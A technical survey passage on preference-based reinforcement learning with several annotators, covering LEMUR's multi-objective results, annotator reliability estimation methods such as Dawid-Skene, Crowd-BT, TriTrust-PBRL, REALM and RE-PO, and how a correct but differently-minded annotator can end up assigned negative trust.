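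Sparsity measures the gaps between policies. It is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring scores across all criteria, divided by the number of policies minus one. X and Y alone have a sparsity of 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. Adding the third attempt lowers it to 0.115, which is better because users have a finer choice. But six nearly identical policies would have a sparsity close to zero, so the figure means little without the hypervolume.

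The table gives the results for LEMUR and Pb-MORL, with standard deviations over the training runs.

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Pb-MORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 11,000 ± 348 | 10,900 ± 574 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| Hopper | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
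| Drawer | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

LEMUR has a clearly higher hypervolume than Pb-MORL on Hopper. On the other three tasks, their hypervolumes are within one standard deviation of each other, and Pb-MORL has the higher average on two. LEMUR has lower sparsity on all four tasks, but the runs vary so much that the difference is clear only on Hopper.

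Hypervolume is a poor guide to usefulness. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that adding an extreme policy nobody wants can raise it a lot, while adding a valuable policy close to existing ones barely changes it. In the guide's example, an algorithm for controlling a dam almost doubled the value to users in one training step, but the hypervolume rose by only 30%. In the drawer task, FPbRL's single policy had an average hypervolume of 2.90 million, higher than that of LEMUR's six policies, even though FPbRL failed to close the drawer.

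### How well the reward models match the annotators

Adikari and colleagues also compared the learned rewards directly with the true ones. The first three columns of numbers give Spearman's rank correlation over individual states, which is 1 if the learned reward ranks the states in the same order as the true reward and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last three columns give a similar measure for whole trajectories.

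| Task | States, LEMUR | States, Pb-MORL | States, FPbRL | Trajectories, LEMUR | Trajectories, Pb-MORL | Trajectories, FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Cheetah | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Drawer | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

LEMUR's models rank states much better than Pb-MORL's on Hopper and the drawer task, and about equally well on Cheetah. The researchers say LEMUR's advantage is largest where the annotators conflict most. But the drawer task and Cheetah have the same profiles, so the weights alone can't explain why LEMUR's advantage differs between them.

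They attribute Pb-MORL's weaker results to pooling, since one model has to average over conflicting labels. An ordinary pooled reward model would have to do this, but the explanation is less convincing for Pb-MORL because its formula includes the weights behind each label. Both scripted annotators on Hopper add up the same scores for speed, height and effort, so a single reward vector can explain all their answers without averaging. On Cheetah, the pooled vector matched the true rewards as well as LEMUR's separate models did. Hopper is therefore the best evidence for separate models, but the cause of the gap there is unclear.

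### Which parts of LEMUR matter

The researchers removed or changed parts of the method one at a time on Cheetah to find out which ones matter. Removing the shared replay buffer hurt performance most. Without relabelling, returns fell modestly. Without the initial exploration, the policies learned faster at first but ended up worse, probably because the annotators had less varied clips to compare.

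Segment length mattered more than how the system chose which segments to compare. With 300 labels per annotator, single-step segments gave faster early progress, but 50-step segments led to better policies in the end. Choosing the pairs for which the reward models' predictions were least certain, from a pool ten times as large, improved results only slightly over random choice.

Performance rose with the number of labels, which ranged from 260 to 5,200 per annotator. The default was 3,900, but 260 were enough for adequate policies on both rewards. If an expert engineer charges $10 per answer, as in the earlier example, 3,900 labels cost $39,000 and 260 cost $2,600.

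Training a separate model for each annotator gives each model fewer labels than a pooled one would have. *PerSPL* (2026) addresses this problem for reward models that adapt to individual users. It predicts each user's judgments on a large shared pool of unlabelled responses, then trains on the high-confidence predictions together with the user's real labels. A robot project could supplement an engineer's labels for wear in the same way, but if the reward model made high-confidence errors about wear, it would then be trained on those errors.

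In another test, the researchers randomly flipped up to 15% of each annotator's labels, following B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. LEMUR still learned reasonably well, while Pb-MORL got worse. Some robustness is expected, since random flips at this rate don't change the ranking in theory. The test doesn't cover errors concentrated on particular pairs, such as those made by someone who can't see wear. Because both annotators' labels were flipped, the test also doesn't show what happens when a reliable engineer works alongside an unreliable one.

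LEMUR also stayed close to the Oracle with three and four annotators on Cheetah, though each added annotator required another reward model. Cheetah's true reward has only two parts, speed and effort, so the extra annotators presumably weighted the same two quantities differently. Handling them is easier than handling an annotator who judges something new.

### Did averaging cause the baseline to fail?

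Adikari and colleagues say the flat curves of the averaging and pooling baselines support their hypothesis that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms learning. But on Cheetah, the annotators hardly conflict. Averaging the profiles (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is close to both, so a policy that does well on the averaged profile should satisfy both annotators.

Other figures from the same study show how small the conflict is. In a separate experiment on blending policies, the researchers list several policies' returns for both annotators. For each policy, both returns are weighted sums of the same two totals, and the weights are known, so one can solve for the totals. The table gives them for two of the policies.

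| Policy | Speed total | Effort total | Return for A | Return for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 4,025 | −208 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| Slower | 1,463 | −146 | 820 | 498 |

Annotator B is supposed to prefer slow, economical movement, but gets about three times as much reward from the faster policy as from the slower one. Speed produces much larger numbers than effort, so it dominates the reward even when its weight is smaller. The researchers also tested stronger conflict, up to a profile of (0.1, 0.9) for B, and LEMUR stayed within 10% of the Oracle. Even with that profile, B's returns would be about 215 for the faster policy and 15 for the slower one. Hopper is probably a better test of conflict, since its annotators differ more. LEMUR reached 81–87% of the Oracle's return on Hopper with the standard profiles and 86–97% with more opposed ones.

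Another experiment shows that an agent can learn from the average. In one version of LEMUR, every update weighted the two annotators randomly instead of using the policy's own weights. Over many updates, the random weights average out to equal ones, so all six policies effectively learned from roughly the same average as the Utilitarian baseline. Their returns matched those of the normal version.

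The baseline's failure on Cheetah therefore probably has another cause. One candidate is the lack of a shared replay buffer, since removing the buffer hurt LEMUR more than any other change. The Utilitarian agent had only its own experience, while LEMUR's policies could learn from six different ways of moving. This explanation is uncertain, because if the six policies divide one budget of steps, removing the shared buffer leaves each with about a sixth of the data, whereas a single agent keeps all of its own. To settle the question, one could train six policies on the fixed average, with a shared buffer, and score them by the best of six.

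The same doubt applies to the pooling baseline. When two annotators both favour faster running, their pooled labels favour it too. The flat curve on Cheetah is therefore weak evidence that pooling conflicting labels stops an agent from learning, though the theory gives good reasons to expect harm when annotators really do conflict.

The experiment with random weights also casts doubt on the value of six different policies. If policies trained without distinct weights do as well, the choice between the six may not matter much on this task. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, warn that standard measures can give a good score to an agent that ignores its weights. They propose checking whether returns rise in the same order as the weights. For LEMUR, this would mean sorting the six policies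 by their weight on annotator A and checking whether A's returns rise with it.

### Learning without known weights

The main version of LEMUR requires the weights behind each label. These are always available for a scripted annotator, because the program uses them to compute its answer. An engineer who prefers attempt Y can explain why, but can't give exact weights, such as 0.35 for speed.

Adikari and colleagues therefore also tested a version that drops this requirement. Each annotator gets three ordinary networks that each return a single score, trained with the standard Bradley–Terry model without profiles or query weights. On Cheetah, the policies still improved steadily for both annotators. The version with known weights did somewhat better and varied less between runs, perhaps because the extra constraints make the fit more stable, though the researchers say they haven't established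 this.

The simpler version is the one a project with human experts could use. It also fits labels about a single criterion, since an engineer who answers only questions about wear doesn't have to weight several criteria against each other. The researchers tested it only on Cheetah, so it is unknown whether it would keep LEMUR's lead on Hopper.

### The trial with human annotators

LEMUR's only human annotators were two of its authors. On Cheetah, one was to prefer fast forward movement and the other calm movement with little effort. Each gave 200 labels in eight sessions, which took less than 30 minutes in total. They watched the same pairs of clips side by side and could choose one clip, call the pair equal or skip it.

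The researchers also trained a separate agent on each person's labels alone. The first learned long, bounding strides, and the second learned a low crouch that covered less ground. LEMUR learned from both people's labels in one run, and the researchers judged one of its policies to be a balance between the two. They present the trial as a proof of concept and give no scores for it, but it does show that 200 labels from a person can produce visibly different behaviour. Both separate agents learned, which is another reason to doubt that a single policy can't learn on this task.

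Each annotator followed a short written instruction about movement that anyone could see in the clips, and neither knew anything that the other didn't. Adikari and colleagues motivate LEMUR with experts who judge safety and long-term wear, but none of their experiments includes such a criterion. A fairer test would give one annotator information that the other lacks, such as the gripper's force readings, and then measure the wear on the gripper after training. This test would also show whether a reward model that sees only the robot's states and actions can learn to predict a judgment based on other information.

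## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

LEMUR gives every label equal weight. It tolerated labels that the researchers flipped at random, but it can't detect when one annotator makes more mistakes than another. Statisticians have known since the 1970s how to estimate each annotator's error rate without the correct answers, by comparing the annotators' labels with each other.

### Dawid and Skene's method

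Suppose three annotators compare attempts X and Y on task success. One of them is right 95% of the time and picks X. The other two are right 60% of the time and pick Y. A majority vote would choose Y. But if neither attempt was more likely to be better beforehand, and the annotators make mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives

odds that X is better = (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60) × (0.40/0.60) = 8.4

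The probability that X is better is therefore 8.4/9.4, or 0.89. Eight of the weaker annotators would all have to pick Y to outweigh the strong one.

This calculation needs each annotator's accuracy, which nobody knows at the start. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate it with expectation–maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden quantities and refitting a model to the guesses:

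1. Take the majority answer for each pair as a first guess at the correct one.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the guesses.
3. Put these accuracies into Bayes' rule, as above, to get a probability for each answer to each pair.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting a label that has a 70% chance of being correct as 0.7 of a correct answer. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

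In the full method, each annotator has a table of error rates, with one rate for every combination of true and reported answer. For comparisons shown in random order, a single accuracy per annotator is enough.

With the three annotators above and many pairs, step 2 gives accuracies of 83%, 76% and 76%. The estimates for the weaker annotators are too high because the majority is wrong on 18% of pairs, and step 2 still credits them for agreeing with it. When the strong annotator alone picks X, the first round gives X a probability of 0.33. The probability passes 0.5 in the fifth round and then slowly approaches 0.89.

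The information comes from how often annotators agree. If an annotator is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Annotators i and j then agree with probability (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2. In the example, the strong annotator agrees with each weak one on 59% of pairs, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. These three rates give three equations for three unknowns. Solving them for the strong annotator gives

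a₁² = (0.18 × 0.18) / 0.04 = 0.81

so a₁ is 0.9 and the accuracy is 95%. But −0.9 also solves the equation. The same agreement rates would arise if the strong annotator were wrong 95% of the time and the others were wrong 60% of the time, so the method has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

Two annotators give only one equation for two unknown reliabilities, and a single annotator gives none. Weak annotators are also of little use for checking how reliable others are. With 300 shared pairs, the 52% agreement rate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than its distance from 50%.

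Shared mistakes distort the estimates more. If two operators watch the same misleading video and give the same answer on every pair, the equations would estimate the operators' accuracy at 100% and the strong annotator's at 59%.

### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's method treats each pair as a separate question, so several people have to label the same pair. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, connects the pairs by giving each item a score. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula, which in this notation is

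Pₖ(X over Y) = qₖ σ(R(X) − R(Y)) + (1 − qₖ) σ(R(Y) − R(X))

Here qₖ is the probability that annotator k follows the scores instead of reversing them. When qₖ is 1, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model; when it is 0.5, the annotator guesses; and when it is 0, the annotator's preferences reverse the scores. If other people's labels put X above Y and Y above Z, a label for Z over X lowers the estimate of qₖ for the annotator who gave it, even if nobody else compared X with Z.

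Crowd-BT alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities. Shejole and colleagues point out that it needs questions with known answers to set the starting reliabilities, and that its inventors didn't prove that it finds a good solution. Shejole and colleagues' method replaces qₖ with a rationality coefficient between −1 and 1. They prove that the fit improves with each round until small changes no longer help, though a better fit may exist elsewhere.

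Unlike a rationality coefficient, qₖ allows for accidental errors on easy pairs. An annotator with qₖ = 0.9 makes mistakes at least 10% of the time, even when the answer is obvious. FactorBT, a 2019 method that Shejole and colleagues also describe, lets some answers depend on irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen.

### From ranking items to training agents

These methods score a fixed list of items, but an agent keeps producing new behaviour, so it needs a reward model that can score segments nobody has labelled. Xue, An and colleagues (2023) tried to make the reward model steadier instead of estimating anyone's reliability in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*. Their network turns each state and action into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables, then computes the reward from those variables. A strong penalty keeps the distribution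 close to a standard normal, which keeps the rewards in a narrow range and reduces their fluctuations. The system takes a weighted average of several such networks, with more weight on those whose distributions lie further from the standard normal, which the researchers treat as a sign of confidence.

For each task, Xue and colleagues created 100 scripted annotators who differed in rationality, short-sightedness and rate of accidental errors (at most 20%). A randomly chosen annotator answered each question. They report that their method restored the performance that PEBBLE loses with such annotators, on walking and manipulation tasks. However, all 100 annotators judged by the same true reward, and none systematically reversed it. The method also ignores who gave each label, so it couldn't detect a bad annotator.

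*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) returned to comparing annotators. As Hosseini and colleagues describe the method, every annotator labels every pair. The system uses these labels to estimate each annotator's reliability, combines the labels into one per pair, and then trains the reward model. It can also identify groups of annotators with a minority view. The drawback is that with five annotators, 1,000 labels cover only 200 different pairs.

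### TriTrust-PBRL

TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), the method that Hosseini and colleagues propose, doesn't need several people to label the same pair. It extends PEBBLE with one trust value, αₖ, for each annotator:

Pₖ(X over Y) = σ(αₖ(R(X) − R(Y)))

Shejole and colleagues use the same formula for a fixed list of items, but in TTP, R is a neural network that can also score new segments. As in their method, the system learns αₖ together with the reward, and αₖ can be negative, which reverses the annotator's labels. An operator who misreads "Which attempt strained the gripper less?" as "Which attempt strained the gripper more?" will give consistently wrong answers, and reversing them recovers their information.

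Training adjusts trust by following the slope of the loss:

∂loss/∂αₖ = Σ [σ(αₖΔR) − y] ΔR

The sum runs over the annotator's labels. ΔR is R(X) − R(Y), and y is 1 if the annotator picked X and 0 if they picked Y. Gradient descent moves αₖ opposite to the slope. For example, if a pair has ΔR = 2 and the annotator's trust is currently 0.5, the model predicts X with probability 0.73.

| Annotator's behaviour | Average slope | Effect on trust |
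|---|---|---|
| Always picks X | −0.54 | Rises |
| Guesses | 0.46 | Falls towards zero |
| Always picks Y | 1.46 | Falls, and keeps falling below zero |

For an annotator who guesses, the average slope is zero at αₖ = 0 and has opposite signs on either side, so the average update moves trust back towards zero. This assumes the reward stays fixed. In training, the reward also changes and each update uses only a small batch of labels, so trust isn't guaranteed to settle at zero.

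The gradient that updates the reward contains the factor αₖ, annotator k's trust value. An annotator with a trust value near zero therefore hardly changes the reward, and one with a negative value shifts it in favour of the attempt they rejected.

The plain formula trains poorly because nothing fixes the scale of the trust values. TTP therefore squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1 and divides them by the largest absolute value, so at least one annotator always has full weight. It also multiplies each annotator's effect on the reward by a second weight, proportional to the absolute value of their trust, which suppresses guessers faster. Hosseini and colleagues tested these changes on a simulated walking task with two reliable annotators, two who guessed and one who reversed the true reward. The full method reached a return of about 950, while a version without the second weight levelled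 off at about 550.

### Why the reward can come out reversed

If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the products αₖΔR stay the same, and so do the predictions. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, with a₁ = ±0.9. The two solutions fit the labels equally well, but an agent trained on the wrong one would try to wear out the gripper.

The starting point determines which of them TTP reaches. All annotators begin with equal trust, and the reward model initially scores everything at zero. The first update is therefore an ordinary pooled fit, which follows the majority, and annotators' trust then diverges according to whether they agree with it. To test this, Hosseini and colleagues generated artificial trajectories with a known reward and trained only the reward model, without an agent. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward pointed in the right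 direction.

| Annotators | Large random starting rewards | Starting rewards of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 18% | 100% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 36% | 100% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

Starting the rewards at zero makes TTP follow the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The researchers also tried all 66 possible mixes of reliable, guessing and reversed annotators in a group of ten. TTP found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal. The starting rewards don't have to be exactly zero. When reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, at least 92% of runs succeeded with starting reward gaps of up to about 0.5, roughly what an ordinary untrained network produces.

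An annotator who reverses only some judgments ends up with little influence. When one annotator in four reversed half of their judgments at random, trust in that annotator settled near zero, and it settled slightly above zero when they reversed a quarter.

### Results on simulated robots

In the main tests with agents, four scripted annotators judged separate sets of pairs, and one of them reversed the true reward. On Sweep-Into, in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, while an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. RIME, which filters out individual labels that look wrong, succeeded about half as often as TTP. PEBBLE and MCP, which mixes labelled examples to soften the effect of bad ones, both stayed near zero. On Cheetah, the running task, TTP earned a return of about 800, and the best alternative earned 570. When the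 annotator who had reversed the reward guessed instead, every method learned and the differences between them shrank.

RIME and MCP were not designed for consistently reversed annotators, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge. Another useful baseline would be PEBBLE trained only on the three reliable annotators' labels, which would show whether reversing the fourth annotator's labels works better than discarding them. The walking task gives some evidence that reversing them is better. With 500 comparisons from two reliable annotators and three who guessed, the agent's return was 263. When a reversed annotator replaced one of the guessers, the return was 533. The same kind of swap helped in three of four matched cases, but the benefit had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

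The researchers also compared TTP with a version of Dawid and Skene's method that used the same reward network, on the walking task with two reliable, two guessing and one reversed annotator. After 200,000 steps, the Dawid and Skene version, which uses the same formula as Crowd-BT, had a return of about 400, while TTP's was above 800. The Dawid and Skene version later levelled off at about 850, against TTP's 950, and fell to roughly 700 near the end. The comparison covers only one task and one mix of annotators, and the scripted annotators had rationality coefficients of 1, 0 or −1, so their errors followed the formula that TTP assumes. The other formula might better fit people who make accidental errors on easy pairs.

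Hosseini and colleagues prove that labels determine the rewards and trust values, apart from the overall sign and an added constant, if comparisons link all the trajectories and pairs judged in common link all the annotators. The experiments with agents don't meet the second condition, because each annotator labelled different pairs. The shared reward network connects the annotators instead, since fitting one person's labels also changes the scores of segments that only others have seen. How well this works depends on how well the network generalises. A network that could score every segment independently could reverse one annotator's trust, along with the scores of the segments only they had judged, and still fit the labels equally well.

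### Expertise that varies with the situation

TTP assigns each annotator one trust value for everything they judge. *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) lets that value depend on the situation. It estimates this kind of varying reliability from labels, whereas Daniels-Koch and Freedman had to supply it in advance. According to Hosseini and colleagues, its formula multiplies the reward gap by a coefficient βₖ(s), where s is the situation, and the system learns these coefficients together with the reward.

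Their experiments used recorded labels for one-step decisions, in which an agent's choice doesn't affect what it faces next. The main setting excludes reversed annotators and uses a set of trusted labels to choose which version of the trained model to keep. The results therefore don't show whether the estimates would stay accurate while a robot's policy keeps changing the segments annotators see.

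Letting reliability vary also makes it harder to interpret an even split. If an engineer picks each of two fast attempts half the time, the attempts may be equally good, or the engineer may be unable to judge fast movement. Labels from someone who can judge fast movement would settle this, but more labels from the same engineer wouldn't.

For language models, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also lets the rationality coefficient depend on context. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) more simply learns a table with one reliability value for each annotator on each task. Such a table would suit a robot project where every label records its criterion.

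### Tests on language models

Most tests with real annotators involve text. REALM trains a language model to classify text while estimating how reliable each annotator is. With K possible answers, it assumes

P(label) = β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

where β is the annotator's reliability. An annotator with a low β has little effect on the model. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four public datasets with crowdworkers' or trained raters' labels and compared it with two ways of merging the labels before training. The table gives accuracy for their 250-million-parameter model.

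| Task | All labels, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

Majority voting was often worse than using every label equally. Dawid and Skene's method recovered most of the available gain on personal attacks but not on toxic comments. Estimating reliability made almost no difference on the emotions data, which trained raters of similar quality had labelled. The gains on the other datasets are probably larger than an ordinary project would see, because the researchers built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the known answers.

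REALM also works when each item has only one label, which makes voting impossible. In that setting, it reached 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for equal weighting.

REALM's reliability estimates were less accurate when there were only two possible answers, as in most preference labels. In a two-answer test with simulated annotators, those who were right 90% of the time should have had a β of 0.8 under the formula. REALM estimated 0.28 to 0.44, though it still ranked the annotators correctly.

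The same test included a case where two of three annotators were wrong 90% of the time. The largest model's accuracy was 26%, well below chance, with equal weighting and 76% with REALM. TTP always failed when most annotators were reversed. REALM probably did better than TTP because the language model already knew something about the answers, so it started closer to the right solution. A robot's reward network usually starts without this knowledge.

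Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply EM to preference labels for chatbots. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to a label's preferred answer, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If p is 0.2, a label from an annotator with η = 0.9 gets w = 0.69, and one from an annotator with η = 0.6 gets w = 0.27. For the second label, training gives a weight of 0.27 to the recorded answer and 0.73 to the other one. Each annotator's new reliability estimate is the average w over their labels, and the process repeats.

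Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, the collection of chatbot comparisons described earlier, using labels from 227 people. They measured how often a language model preferred the trained chatbot's answers to reference answers, after correcting for length. RE-PO raised this win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for one chatbot and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another. They didn't compare this with a version that used one reliability value for everyone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from estimating each annotator's reliability separately.

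Their largest improvement, on another dataset, used no information about annotators. They treated all labels as coming from one source, and the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. That result depended on starting with an estimated reliability of 0.9. Other starting values raised the win rate only to between 30.9% and 31.4%.

RE-PO's estimates also depend on the model already being roughly right. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities match the true preferences, and warn that a badly mistaken model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. Hosseini and colleagues say that RGPO, a related method Huang and colleagues published in 2026, makes larger updates where reliable annotators agree.

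### When one engineer judges wear alone

All methods that tell good annotators from bad ones compare annotators with each other, either on the same pairs or through a shared reward model. Collecting labels separately for each criterion can make this comparison impossible. For example, several operators may judge task success, so their labels can be compared, but if only one engineer judges wear, nobody else's labels can reveal that engineer's mistakes.

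TTP divides all trust values by the largest in magnitude, so a lone annotator always ends up with a trust value of 1 or −1, even if they guess. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, a less reliable engineer produces smaller reward gaps, which also affects how the wear reward combines with the others. A designer can't tell from the labels whether the engineer is unsure or the attempts cause similar wear.

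Also asking operators about wear wouldn't help if they can only guess. Their a would be zero, so they would agree with the engineer half the time whatever the engineer's accuracy. The engineer could also answer some questions about task success, where operators can provide a check. This might reveal carelessness, but it wouldn't show whether the engineer reads the force data correctly.

An engineer's labels can still provide some evidence about each other. If the reward model learns from most of them that high force causes wear, a label that contradicts this looks suspicious. When Cao and colleagues added random errors to the labels of one simulated annotator, RE-PO's estimate of the annotator's reliability closely followed the true value. But if the engineer always mistakes a noisy joint for gripper wear, the reward model will learn the same mistake and all the labels will look correct.

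Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, also estimate one person's expertise without comparing that person with others. They use demonstrations and assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already knows. They define expertise as how well a person's choices serve that person's own objective, so someone who consistently pursued a mistaken idea of wear would still count as an expert.

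### Substitutes for other annotators

A project with a single engineer can look for mistakes in other ways, but each finds only some kinds.

| Check | Random errors | Habits of one engineer | Habits that engineers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Yes | No | No |
| Cycles | Some | No | No |
| Test pairs with known answers | Yes | If the test covers them | If the answers come from measurement |
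| Second engineer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measured wear | Only on average | Yes | Yes |

**Repeated questions.** The system can show the engineer an old pair again with the two clips swapped. An engineer who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will choose the same clip both times on 90.5% of pairs. Fifty repeats would cost $500 at the earlier price of $10 per answer, and would narrow the engineer's accuracy only to between about 90% and 99%. An engineer who remembers the first answer will also look more consistent than they are.

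If the engineer judges that X causes less wear than Y, Y less than Z, and Z less than X, the answers form a cycle, and at least one must be wrong. Checking for cycles requires no extra comparisons if the project has already collected all three. But an engineer who guesses would produce a cycle in only 25% of such triples, and one who is right 95% of the time would do so in about 5%. A single wrong answer creates a cycle only if it compares the best attempt with the worst. Any other single error gives a consistent but wrong order. An engineer who reversed every answer would never produce a cycle.

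Shejole and colleagues describe questions with known answers as the default way to check annotators on many crowdsourcing platforms, but note that they are costly and often unavailable. For wear, the project team could record the same movement twice with different gripping forces, if they know that the higher force causes more wear. Twenty such pairs would identify an engineer who guesses, since guessing gives 15 or more correct answers only 2% of the time. They would also identify an engineer who consistently reverses the answers. They would be much less useful for distinguishing good engineers from mediocre ones, because an engineer with 85% accuracy would get at least 18 right 40% of the time. Pairs made this way may also be easier than ordinary ones, which would make the engineer look too accurate.

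Asking a second engineer to judge 50 of the same pairs would also cost $500. If one engineer has a habit that affects 10% of pairs, a random sample of 50 is almost certain to include some of them. The engineers' agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which of them is wrong, since 90.5% agreement fits two engineers who are each right 95% of the time, or one who is always right and one who is right 90.5% of the time. Having them discuss the five or so pairs they disagree on, with the force readings in front of them, may be more useful. But they won't notice a mistaken rule that both learned in training.

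**Measured wear.** The project can also run several policies for a thousand placements each, measure how much material the gripper's fingers lose, and compare the results with the learned wear reward. If the reward ranks five policies in the same order as the measurements, the match is unlikely to be chance, since a random ranking would match only once in 120 tries. This check can catch errors that every engineer makes. But it takes 5,000 placements and wears the gripper a lot, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the labels or the reward model caused it. It also gives only one total per policy, so it can't correct individual labels. If it became practical to repeat the measurement for many different movements, the project could train the wear reward directly on the results instead of on the engineer's comparisons.

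## Telling mistakes from different criteria

Methods that estimate annotator reliability treat disagreement with the shared reward as error. But an engineer who judges wear while everyone else judges task success will often disagree with that reward and still be right. If the labels don't record the criterion used, no single label can distinguish this engineer from a careless or confused one.

### How a correct engineer ends up reversed

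Suppose a project asks only which attempt is better. Most labels come from operators, who look at task success, so the shared reward mostly reflects success. The engineer looks at wear and agrees with the shared reward on 30% of pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every pair have a reward gap of 1. TTP, which learns a trust value α for each annotator, then predicts that the engineer agrees with the reward with probability σ(α). The best fit is

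σ(α) = 0.3, so α = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85

Negative trust reverses the engineer's labels, so each time the engineer picks the gentler attempt, training raises the score of the rougher one. This does the most damage where the operators see no difference. Suppose two attempts place the part equally fast and well, but one strains the gripper. The operators split evenly, and the engineer picks the gentle attempt 95% of the time. If both sides supply the same number of labels, with trust fixed at 1 for the operators and −0.85 for the engineer, the best fit scores the rough attempt about 0.9 higher than the gentle one. With the operators' labels alone, the two would score the same.

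The fitted trust also depends heavily on which clips the annotators happened to see. The table assumes that the engineer is right about wear 95% of the time and that the shared reward ranks success perfectly.

| Pairs in which the more successful attempt is also gentler | Engineer's agreement with the reward | Fitted trust |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 28% | 30% | −0.85 |
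| 10% | 14% | −1.82 |

The same engineer could therefore look like a good judge of success, a guesser or a saboteur. Trust in the engineer would probably fall as the agent improves. Early in training, a clumsy attempt may both drop the part and strain the gripper, so both criteria lead to the same choice of clip. Once the policy stops making such errors, most of the remaining choices are between faster work and less wear.

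Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust in TTP is appropriate only when annotators share an underlying objective, and that reversing a dissenter's judgments could otherwise override valid preferences. Their experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because all their scripted annotators judged by the same true reward.

A simple safeguard is to stop trust from going below zero. The engineer's labels would then have no influence, so the project would lose the information about wear but would not reward wear. It would also lose the ability to correct for annotators who reverse their answers. It may be better to treat a negative trust value as a prompt to find out what the annotator was judging.

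### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues sampled pairs of chatbot answers that annotators disagreed about from two public collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories and found that most disagreements involve something other than error.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
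| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds to about 160% because many disagreements had more than one cause. The researchers group length, format, taste and complexity as matters of style. Complexity is the closest to the difference between an operator and an engineer, because how much technical detail people want depends on what they already know. Length and format have no obvious counterpart in robot clips, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over.

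The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators for their reasons. When three researchers did this separately for 50 disagreements from each collection, their agreement on the full set of causes was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The row for errors is also ambiguous. It may include mistakes, where one annotator missed a false statement, and differences in values, where both noticed it but disagreed about how much it mattered.

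Reward models are poor at detecting disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model's scores separate disputed pairs of answers from agreed ones. Models that give each answer a single score, including two large models that were state of the art at the time, got between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. A small gap between two scores is therefore not a sign that people disagree.

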